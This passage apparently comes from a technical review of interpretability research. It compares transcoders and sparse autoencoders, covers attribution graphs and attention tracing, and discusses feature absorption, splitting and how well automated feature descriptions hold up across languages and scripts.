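The adjustment reduces a weight of 5 to 0 if the two features never occur together, and a weight of 1 to 0.4 if the earlier feature's activation averages 0.4 when the later one is active. After the adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest links made sense. But it also promotes some very small weights, and it removes links through which one feature consistently prevents another from activating, since the two never occur together. It also makes the result depend on a corpus again.

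*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a program that considers only links far stronger than the rest. It collects tokens with unusually high de-embedding entries, adds the tokens already assigned to strongly linked features in earlier layers, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps only those that activate the feature. This requires no corpus or explainer model, and for features that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions scored as well as or better than those from existing methods. If a feature depends on context, there may be no token that activates it reliably, in which case WeightLens produces no description.

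For those features, the researchers built CircuitLens, which returns to a corpus but uses the weights to interpret it. It samples 100 activations from across a feature's range and calculates which earlier tokens contributed most through attention. It then hides the rest of each passage from the explainer model. It groups passages by the features and heads that contributed to them, so if a feature has two unrelated triggers, the explainer can describe each group separately before combining the descriptions.

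### Tracing one activation on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied individual prompts, where they could measure every contribution directly. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer but add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_dec(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

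Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. In the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the cross-layer version gathered them into features in the first layer. The shorter path may be less faithful to the model, because it hid what the ordinary transcoders showed, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer.

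The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest one for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the team adds back the remaining error at each layer and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model, so that the modified model reproduces the original's output exactly.

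They present the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

edge = a_s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up the direct link and every route through the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a feature, together with its bias, add up to its value before the activation threshold. The graph therefore gives a complete account of why the feature activated on that prompt, apart from the errors and the quantities held fixed. Hanna and Ameisen make the same qualification about the graphs they used to study planning in Qwen-3 models.

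For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a feature that promotes "DAG" is active at the end of the prompt. Its inputs come from features that promote the individual letters in the right positions, and those features receive input from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

The researchers got an unusually complete view of what activates features in arithmetic by running Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recording where each feature was active. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. From ordinary text examples alone, the researchers had mistaken a feature of this kind for one that marks any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed. The sum 7 + 8 also ends in 5, but the model has other features for it.

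The form of the encoder explains why such intermediate features are necessary. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has a value f(a, b) that is a term for a plus a term for b plus a constant. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "sums to 5" in one step.

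The graphs describe the modified model, so their accuracy for the original has to be tested. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. This agreement arises partly because fixing the attention patterns almost guarantees that direct effects match. Indirect effects are a better test, and predictions of them became much less accurate over many layers. In one case, Claude refused a scrambled request to write malware, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

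Better dictionaries reduce this problem gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) chooses the most active features across all layers rather than a fixed number in each layer. With the same total number of active features, this raised the share of influence that reaches the output without passing through any error by 0.04. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* builds its replacement models from the model's own neurons instead.

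Even an accurate graph covers only one prompt. A joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al.) compares the graphs to execution traces, because they can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The problem of the Polish surnames therefore returns, since fully explaining one activation does not show what else would activate the feature.

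### Why a head attended to a word

Attribution graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Before normalisation across tokens, a head's score for attending from one position to another is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where x_q and x_k are the vectors at the two positions and W_QK is a fixed matrix. If each vector is a sum of features with activations a and decoder vectors v, then

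score = sum over pairs (i, j) of a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

The largest terms show which feature at the current word matched which feature at the earlier one. At the first "Sally", some heads matched features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This brought information from "Aunt" to "Sally" and helped activate a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched on features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the matching step of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

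In another case, the contributing features alone could not explain what activated a later one. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku activated a feature for plausible properties of things. When asked whether it is red, Haiku activated a feature for discordant statements. Both features received much of their input from similar features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did so when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the matching step of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

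The method does not fully explain where a head attends, because a word with a high score can still get little attention if other words score higher. The number of paths through attention heads also grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues kept the paths short by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This gives up the main advantage of transcoders, because the links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

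In February 2026, the *Llamascopium* project from OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, introduced "complete replacement models", which keep the transcoders and add sparse features for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that builds such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features behind each attention link. Errors may be harder to control in this design, because when Kamath and colleagues tried a similar replacement for attention layers, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs.

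## Whether transcoder features are easier to describe than autoencoder features

Tracing a feature's triggers through the weights is useful only if people can understand the features along the way. Transcoder features have simpler links between them than SAE features do, but this would be less helpful if they were also harder to describe. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds in a blind rating.

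They took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs of the same MLP. They shuffled the features together and read the passages that activated each one most strongly. They checked which kind each feature was only after judging all 100.

| Judgement | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
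| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A lead of three features in 50 could easily be due to chance. It is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so either kind of feature could be easier to describe. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded only that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features.

The two groups differed more clearly in how many of their interpretable features were context-free, or tied to a single token. The SAE had 16 and the transcoder had six. That leaves 22 SAE features and 35 transcoder features with a recognisable pattern that depended on context. Single-token features are easy to describe, as Anthropic's experiment with shuffled weights showed, so easy cases make up more of the SAE's total of 38 than of the transcoder's 41. However, the comparison covers only one layer of one model, and the raters read only top examples, so it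 does not cover weaker activations.

### Skip transcoders and their scores

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a much stronger case for transcoders. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which computes

output = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The term W_skip x is the direct linear path, and W_skip is learned along with the other weights. An ordinary transcoder with k active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most k directions, whereas an MLP can respond along many more. The skip term reduces this difference.

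A skip term can also change what the features have to detect. Suppose an MLP with a single input x computes 2x + ReLU(x − 3). Without a skip term, some feature must be active for every positive x to produce the 2x. With W_skip = 2, one feature that activates when x is above 3 is enough. The skip term is not part of the encoder, so it affects what activates a feature only by changing what the encoder learns.

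The researchers trained SAEs and skip transcoders for the MLPs of four models, and also trained ordinary transcoders for the smallest. All used TopK and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. The SAEs encoded the MLP's output, not its input. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the feature descriptions with EleutherAI's pipeline. To describe each feature, it used 40 activating passages, four from each tenth of the activation range. For scoring, it was tested on 50 activating and 50 inactive passages.

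The table gives the SAE's result first and the skip transcoder's second, for dictionaries with 32 active features per token. The last column is the percentage increase in the language model's loss when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's, so lower is better.

| Model | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.47 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
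| Pythia-410M | 72.7 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 / 79.4 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 / 79.6 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

The skip transcoder did better on every measure in every model. The detection and fuzzing scores come from about 500 features per dictionary, so gaps of 4 to 12 points are too large to be sampling noise. The simulation scores are less certain because they come from only 50 features.

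Transcoders achieved most of the gain without the skip term. On Pythia-160M, the ordinary transcoder scored 78.7 percent on detection and 85.4 percent on fuzzing, close to the skip transcoder. But it raised the model's loss by 1.23 percent, slightly more than the SAE did. Adding the skip term mainly removed this increase in loss. Dunefsky and colleagues had found ordinary transcoders at least as good as MLP-output SAEs on loss at a given sparsity, but they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

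Descriptions of both autoencoder and transcoder features became less accurate as the activating passages moved from the strongest tenth to the weakest, as Paulo and Belrose also found using intruder detection. Accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders, with or without the skip term, and Paulo and colleagues infer that transcoder features probably represent a single concept across more of their activation range.

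A broader description could produce the same pattern by matching more of the weak activations, but it would also match more inactive passages. Transcoders had a lower false-positive rate, which supports the researchers' interpretation. This support is limited because the pipeline normally uses random inactive passages.

Some of the transcoders' advantage could come from how often their features are active. The transcoders had fewer features that were active on a large share of tokens and more that were rarely active, although the researchers did not consider the difference significant. A rough description of a rare, narrow feature is often enough to tell the passages that activate it from random ones.

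Poor reconstruction by the SAEs is a less likely explanation for the gap in description scores. The Gemma SAEs were a weak baseline, explaining only 17 to 22 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs at the four layers tested, compared with 67 to 82 percent for the skip transcoders. Yet Gemma had the smallest gap. The gap was nearly three times as large on Pythia-160M, where the SAEs explained at least 76 percent of the variance in every layer tested. All of these scores come from the same pipeline, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that pipeline choices can affect scores more than the dictionaries do.

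### What the encoder reads

Paulo and colleagues advise researchers to replace SAEs on MLP outputs with transcoders, ideally skip transcoders. Their scores support that advice when the goal is to describe features. The scores are weaker evidence that training a dictionary to imitate an MLP makes its features easier to describe, because the SAE and the transcoder also take different vectors as input.

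| Dictionary | Encoder reads | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP inputs | MLP input | MLP input |
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output |
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP output | MLP output |

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on MLP inputs, so only the training target differed, and found little difference in interpretability. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs, so the target was the same but the encoder's input differed, and found a large gap. On Pythia-410M, which both studies included, the skip transcoder led by 11 points on both detection and fuzzing, but the ordinary transcoder led by only three features out of 50 in the blind rating.

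This contrast suggests, but does not prove, that where a dictionary reads from matters, perhaps because features in an MLP's input are easier to describe however the dictionary is trained. The blind rating was too small to rule out an advantage of 11 points, and it used human judgements of top examples instead of automated scores across the activation range.

A controlled comparison would train all three dictionaries on the same layer and tokens, with the same number of features and the same sparsity, and score them with one pipeline. If the SAE on MLP inputs scored as well as the transcoder, the gap would be explained by reading the MLP's input instead of its output. If it scored as poorly as the SAE on MLP outputs, the transcoder's advantage would come from being trained to predict the output from the input. A score in between would mean that both contribute.

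Two large public collections lack SAEs on the MLP inputs, which are needed for the comparison. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides transcoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, along with SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall and colleagues, includes transcoders with and without the skip term, in the same sizes as many of its SAEs, so researchers could use it to measure the effect of the skip term alone.

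*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that does train SAEs on MLP inputs, pairing each with an SAE on the outputs and adding a training term that keeps the connections between the two sparse. The paper argues that a meaningful quantitative comparison with transcoders is not yet possible because the two methods explain an MLP in different ways. A transcoder feature shows that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE shows which few input features produced an output feature. That objection applies to explanations of the computation, so researchers could still compare how well short descriptions predict when each kind of feature is active, although the extra training term would make this an imperfect version of the controlled test.

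In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. These neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers then trained an SAE on the outputs of one MLP and a transcoder on the same layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, to see which would recover the known neurons.

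For each neuron, the researchers found the learned feature whose decoder vector was closest to the vector that the neuron adds to the output. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they have the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active features or used other types of dictionary.

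The result is striking because the model meets the SAE's assumptions exactly. Every MLP output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that training a transcoder to imitate a computation makes it less likely to learn features that reconstruct the output well but do not match the model's own units.

The encoder's input offers another explanation. If a neuron i adds a vector v_i of length 1, scaled by its activation a_i, then reading the MLP's output along v_i gives

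v_i · output = a_i + Σ a_j (v_i · v_j)

where the sum runs over the other active neurons. With 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. If a neuron with activation 5 has a vector whose dot product with v_i is 0.3, it contributes 1.5 to this reading even when neuron i is off. A threshold of 1.5 would remove the false activation, but also any genuine activation weaker than that. A transcoder avoids this particular problem because it reads the MLP's input, from which the neurons themselves compute their activations. If something similar happens in ordinary models, it could help explain why the descriptions of MLP-output SAE features did worse at weak activations.

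The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not include an SAE on MLP inputs. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder still did better when its rule for choosing active features differed from the model's. But in each version, its encoder computed weighted sums of the MLP's input, as the neurons do. Transcoders may have a similar advantage in ordinary models, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that some transcoder features closely match single neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the two dictionaries by their vectors and did not test how well anyone could describe their features.

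### Sparse probing and absorption

Besides scoring descriptions, Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries on two tests from SAEBench, a public set of benchmarks for SAEs. In sparse probing, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from a few features. A high score means that those features carry the relevant information.

Neither kind scored consistently higher across the models. On Pythia-160M, skip transcoders scored higher in five of the six layers tested, averaging 70.0 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs scored higher by 1 to 4 points in all three layers with results for both. On Llama 3.2 1B, the layers were almost evenly split between the two. The researchers were surprised that transcoders did this well, since their training does not require them to preserve all the information in a vector.

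The other test measured absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate in some of the cases it should because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that start with L might not activate on "lion" if another feature covers that word. Paulo and colleagues say the two kinds performed similarly on this test, but that the results were noisy. The gaps in individual layers were often large. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the absorption score was 80.7 percent for the SAE and 4.7 percent for the skip transcoder, while in layer 14 it was 0.1 percent for the SAE and 52.0 percent for the skip transcoder. Across the three models, the SAE had less absorption in 11 of 18 layers.

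Absorption creates exceptions that a description based on the top examples may miss. The skip transcoders' higher detection scores do not show that their features have fewer of these exceptions, because random inactive passages would rarely include one such as "lion".

### Features that follow the rules of Othello

Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that might activate a feature in language, but a list for a board game can come much closer to complete. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players capture pieces by trapping them in a line. The model's only input was sequences of random legal moves on a 6 × 6 board. A program can replay any game and work out exactly what was on the board when a feature was active.

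Zhang trained a transcoder to replace each MLP, and an SAE on the residual stream at the end of each layer. Both had 8,192 features and were trained with the same loss, which combined the error in predicting the next move with a penalty on the number of active features. Neither had to reconstruct a vector. The two kinds differ in where they sit in the model.

For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that predicts whether the feature is active. The questions drew on about 700 facts about the game, such as whether an opponent's piece is on a given square. A short rule, that nobody had yet played on square 22 or square 27, predicted one transcoder feature in the first layer with an F1 of 1.00. The table shows the share of features whose trees scored above each of two F1 thresholds.

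| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.1% | 35.8% | 84.9% | 50.2% |
| Second | 16.7% | 28.2% | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| Third | 10.4% | 20.7% | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 15.4% | 48.7% | 63.5% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 10.2% | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| Sixth | 1.8% | 6.8% | 70.8% | 43.3% |

Whether transcoder features are easier to describe than SAE features depends on how exact the rule has to be. SAEs had more features with nearly perfect rules in every layer after the first, but transcoders had more features that met the looser threshold in four of the six layers. Zhang concludes that SAE features are cleaner in the first five layers, and reports that 85.4 percent of SAE features are simple, compared with 68.5 percent of transcoder features. The SAE figure is hard to reconcile with the counts for each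 layer, where at most 64 percent of SAE features meet even the looser threshold.

Duplicate rules also complicate the comparison, because a dictionary could raise its percentage by learning the same easy condition many times. In the first layer, the 617 SAE features analysed had only 312 different rules, while the 258 transcoder features had 243. In every layer, a larger share of SAE features than transcoder features repeated a rule.

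Zhang also sampled equal numbers of active and inactive positions, so these F1 scores overstate precision, as balanced tests do for language features. For a feature active in 1 percent of positions, a tree could score 0.99 even if half of the activations it predicts in ordinary games are false.

The percentages do not carry over to language, which has no fixed rules and far more possible conditions. Zhang's comparison also differs from that of Paulo and colleagues because Zhang's SAEs read the residual stream, which also contains what earlier layers have added. Even in Othello, neither single trees nor a more powerful method that combines 100 trees could describe about 13 percent of transcoder features and 20 percent of SAE features. Zhang attributes this mainly to facts missing from the list of 700. A language feature can likewise score poorly because the explainer lacks the right concept.

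The effect of the threshold is more likely to carry over. Detection and fuzzing tolerate approximate descriptions, so they resemble the looser Othello threshold more than the strict one. Transcoders could still score higher than autoencoders on those tests even if they have fewer features whose activation conditions anyone can state exactly.

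## How descriptions miss, overreach or fail to single out a feature

A feature's activation condition can be hard to state in words because it depends on the other features in the dictionary. Training pushes an SAE or transcoder to keep few features active at once, so when two features could both cover an input, keeping one of them off often lowers the training loss. A description written from one feature's examples doesn't capture this dependence.

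### How concepts split

A larger SAE may have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained classifiers to predict a token's first letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. They counted a split if an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

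Splitting a feature need not make descriptions worse, since "starts with a capital L" is as clear as "starts with L". It becomes a problem when no feature is left for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for periods, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the model may use that broader concept.

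### Why a general feature develops exceptions

In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma feature that seems to mean "starts with S" and identifies such tokens with an F1 of 0.81, but does not activate on "short". A second feature, which activates on variants of "short", carries the first-letter information instead. When the researchers switched off this second feature, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" direction from its decoder vector.

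A small calculation shows why training produces such exceptions. Let u be the direction for "starts with L" and v the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the token "lion", the SAE has to reconstruct u + v, and it can do so in two ways:

two features: 1 × u + 1 × v, with a summed activation of 2

one feature: √2 × (u + v)/√2, with a summed activation of √2, or about 1.41

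Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The figure of 1.41 assumes decoder vectors of length 1. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the single decoder vector is u + v itself, so the summed activation falls from 2 to 1. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but the single feature still takes up one of the k places instead of two.

The "starts with L" feature must still activate on other words, so its encoder vector changes from u to u − v:

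on other words that start with L: (u − v) · u = 1

on "lion": (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0

The feature now activates on tokens that start with L, except where another feature covers them. The Arabic-script feature's failure to activate on "al-" fits this pattern, since another feature was active on exactly those tokens. The model still has the information, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

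Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known properties. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one property could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the pattern above. The exception can also be partial. After the researchers let the strength of the general property vary slightly, its feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both properties were present at full strength. A clear instance of the concept can therefore produce a weak activation, and anyone who ignores weak activations would mistake a partial exception for a complete one.

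### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's own activations to identify first letters. Their absorption rate is

absorption rate = tokens with absorption / tokens that the classifier gets right

The test for absorption counts a token only if every feature for the token's first letter is off and one other feature, whose decoder vector points partly in the letter's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. This leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features together produce the effect, so the measured rate is probably too low. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information to a later token.

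Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They describe absorption as a loss of recall because they treat the feature as the classifier. In detection, the description is the classifier, so absorption lowers its precision.

A word's first letter is easy to check, but it is an unusual kind of concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and measures partial and full absorption separately. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound that predicts where absorption appears in synthetic hierarchies. This supports the explanation but does not show how often absorption occurs for ordinary concepts.

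### Training general features to stand alone

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by changing what the SAE has to reconstruct. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains a series of smaller SAEs. Apart from an auxiliary term that revives unused features, the loss is

loss = Σ ‖x − reconstruction from the first m features‖²

where the sum runs over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the "starts with L" feature is among the first 2,048 and the "lion" feature is not, the smallest SAE has to reconstruct u + v without the "lion" feature. Leaving the general feature off gives a squared error of 2, and turning it on cuts the error to 1. The exception that used to save on sparsity now costs accuracy. Two features in the same group can still absorb each other, since they are always available together.

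On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one feature per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70 percent of the variance in the model's activations instead of 72 percent, and took about 50 percent longer to train. *C²R* (2026) reports the least absorption and splitting among SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy, but excludes Matryoshka SAEs from that group.

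The Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than the BatchTopK SAE, but its features got about the same description scores when GPT-4o mini judged 1,000 features from each. That score alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer the SAE with far fewer exceptions.

### Features with several triggers

Absorption leaves a feature with fewer triggers than its description suggests. A single short description of a polysemantic feature, by contrast, may cover only one of its triggers. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore gives every feature five descriptions.

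PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a feature's activations, converts them to vectors and sorts them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. If the five descriptions resemble one another, the feature probably has one trigger. OpenAI had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but the triggers PRISM describes for it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

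The researchers score a description by the AUROC for separating newly written text that fits the description from control text, much as Puri and colleagues measure clarity. The last column below gives the score of an earlier method. For GPT-2 XL this is OpenAI's method, and for the rest it is a method that also uses a feature's effect on the output.

| Units described | Best of five | Average of five | Earlier method |
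|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Some of the gain in the first column comes from counting only the best of five descriptions. When the researchers paired GPT-2 XL neurons with descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real descriptions scored much higher, so PRISM does find triggers, but a typical one of the five was no better than OpenAI's single description. The researchers also scored each description separately, so the scores do not show how much of a feature's activity the five cover together.

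Scores for SAE features are close to chance. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes this as evidence that neurons are easier to describe reliably. But the method may suit neurons better, because it selects passages of 512 tokens by their average activation, and a sparse feature may be active on only a few tokens in a passage. The published AUROC formula also counts ties as zero, so a feature that is zero on both texts would count as a failure, which might explain how an average could fall to 0.43.

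### New text that fits the description

Writing new text is a good way to find exceptions that a search for activating passages would never return. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, a language model reads passages that activate a feature, rather than a description of it, and writes others with the same meaning. The researchers then measure how often the feature activates on the new passages. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate. Human raters confirmed that the new passages resembled the originals, so poor writing by the language model is not the main cause.

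Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven types tested. Puri and colleagues similarly found that clarity fell in larger SAEs. Absorption could explain both results, since it also increases with width, but so could the finer division of concepts in larger SAEs.

A description that is too broad produces the same symptom. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. One feature's description was about web development instructions, but text written from it didn't activate the feature. Text written from a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its code objects, produced high activations. The other feature was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were selected to show the paper's method at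 its best, so they don't show how common the error is.

### The same meaning in another language or script

New English text can't show whether a feature described by its topic also responds to that topic in other languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a much stricter test using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script to the other without loss, changing the script but not the language, wording or meaning.

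Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B. Up to 57 percent of the features active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase were active on both, compared with an average of 13 percent for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning.

Karne then tested individual descriptions from Neuronpedia. Each feature had to be active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and its description had to concern content rather than language or form. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

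| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English. For example, a feature described as "Olympic athletes" was inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired skier.

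The comparison between languages is not entirely fair to Serbian. Karne chose features that were already active on the English and Russian versions of the sentence, which makes misses in those languages less likely. The comparison between scripts does not have this problem, because Karne used neither Serbian version to select features. Since Russian uses Cyrillic, the selection should if anything have favoured Serbian Cyrillic. Yet Serbian Cyrillic did worse than Serbian Latin, and the gap grew with depth. Karne suggests that the model saw little Serbian Cyrillic in training. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

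These percentages also depend on checking only the last token of each sentence. A feature for athletes might have been active earlier, at the skier's name. Even so, the results show that a description can name the right topic and still predict activations that do not occur, without its wording indicating where those predictions fail.

### Conditions spread over a passage

Some properties, such as a change of plan, may not belong to any one token. A token-level feature for backtracking in an argument might instead track the word "wait". It would then miss "the route is blocked; let's return" and activate on "please wait by the entrance". Earlier tests on candidate reasoning features found this dependence on associated words.

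Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs that produce one set of activations for a whole passage. The simplest version, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's activation vectors over all the tokens and encodes the result:

μ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

z = encoder(μ)

Averaging over tokens changes which inputs can activate a feature. For example, a feature might activate on a 128-token passage when the tokens' average match with its encoder vector exceeds 0.2. If every token has a match of 0.3, the feature activates. If one token has a match of 10 and the rest have 0, the average is about 0.08 and the feature stays off. A token-level feature with a threshold of 1 would stay off in the first case and activate in the second.

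The researchers trained on passages of 32 to 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B and tested descriptions on passages of 128 tokens. They had a judge read ten strongly activating passages for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2 percent of features in a token-level BatchTopK SAE.

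Wang and colleagues searched each dictionary for the best backtracking feature, then removed cue words such as "wait" from new test passages. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 percent of these passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 percent. With the cue words left in, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall on reasoning passages overall, so Mean-Chunk's advantage is mainly on passages without cue words.

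Mean-Chunk features cannot show which part of a passage mattered, because each has only one activation for the whole passage. The count of high-level features is also based on strong activations, so it provides little information about weaker ones. But a person or language model describing a feature such as "a plan is revised" at least has the right unit of text to look at.

### One description for many features

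An accurate description may still fail to identify a feature because it also fits others. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and measured it in 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels. About 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

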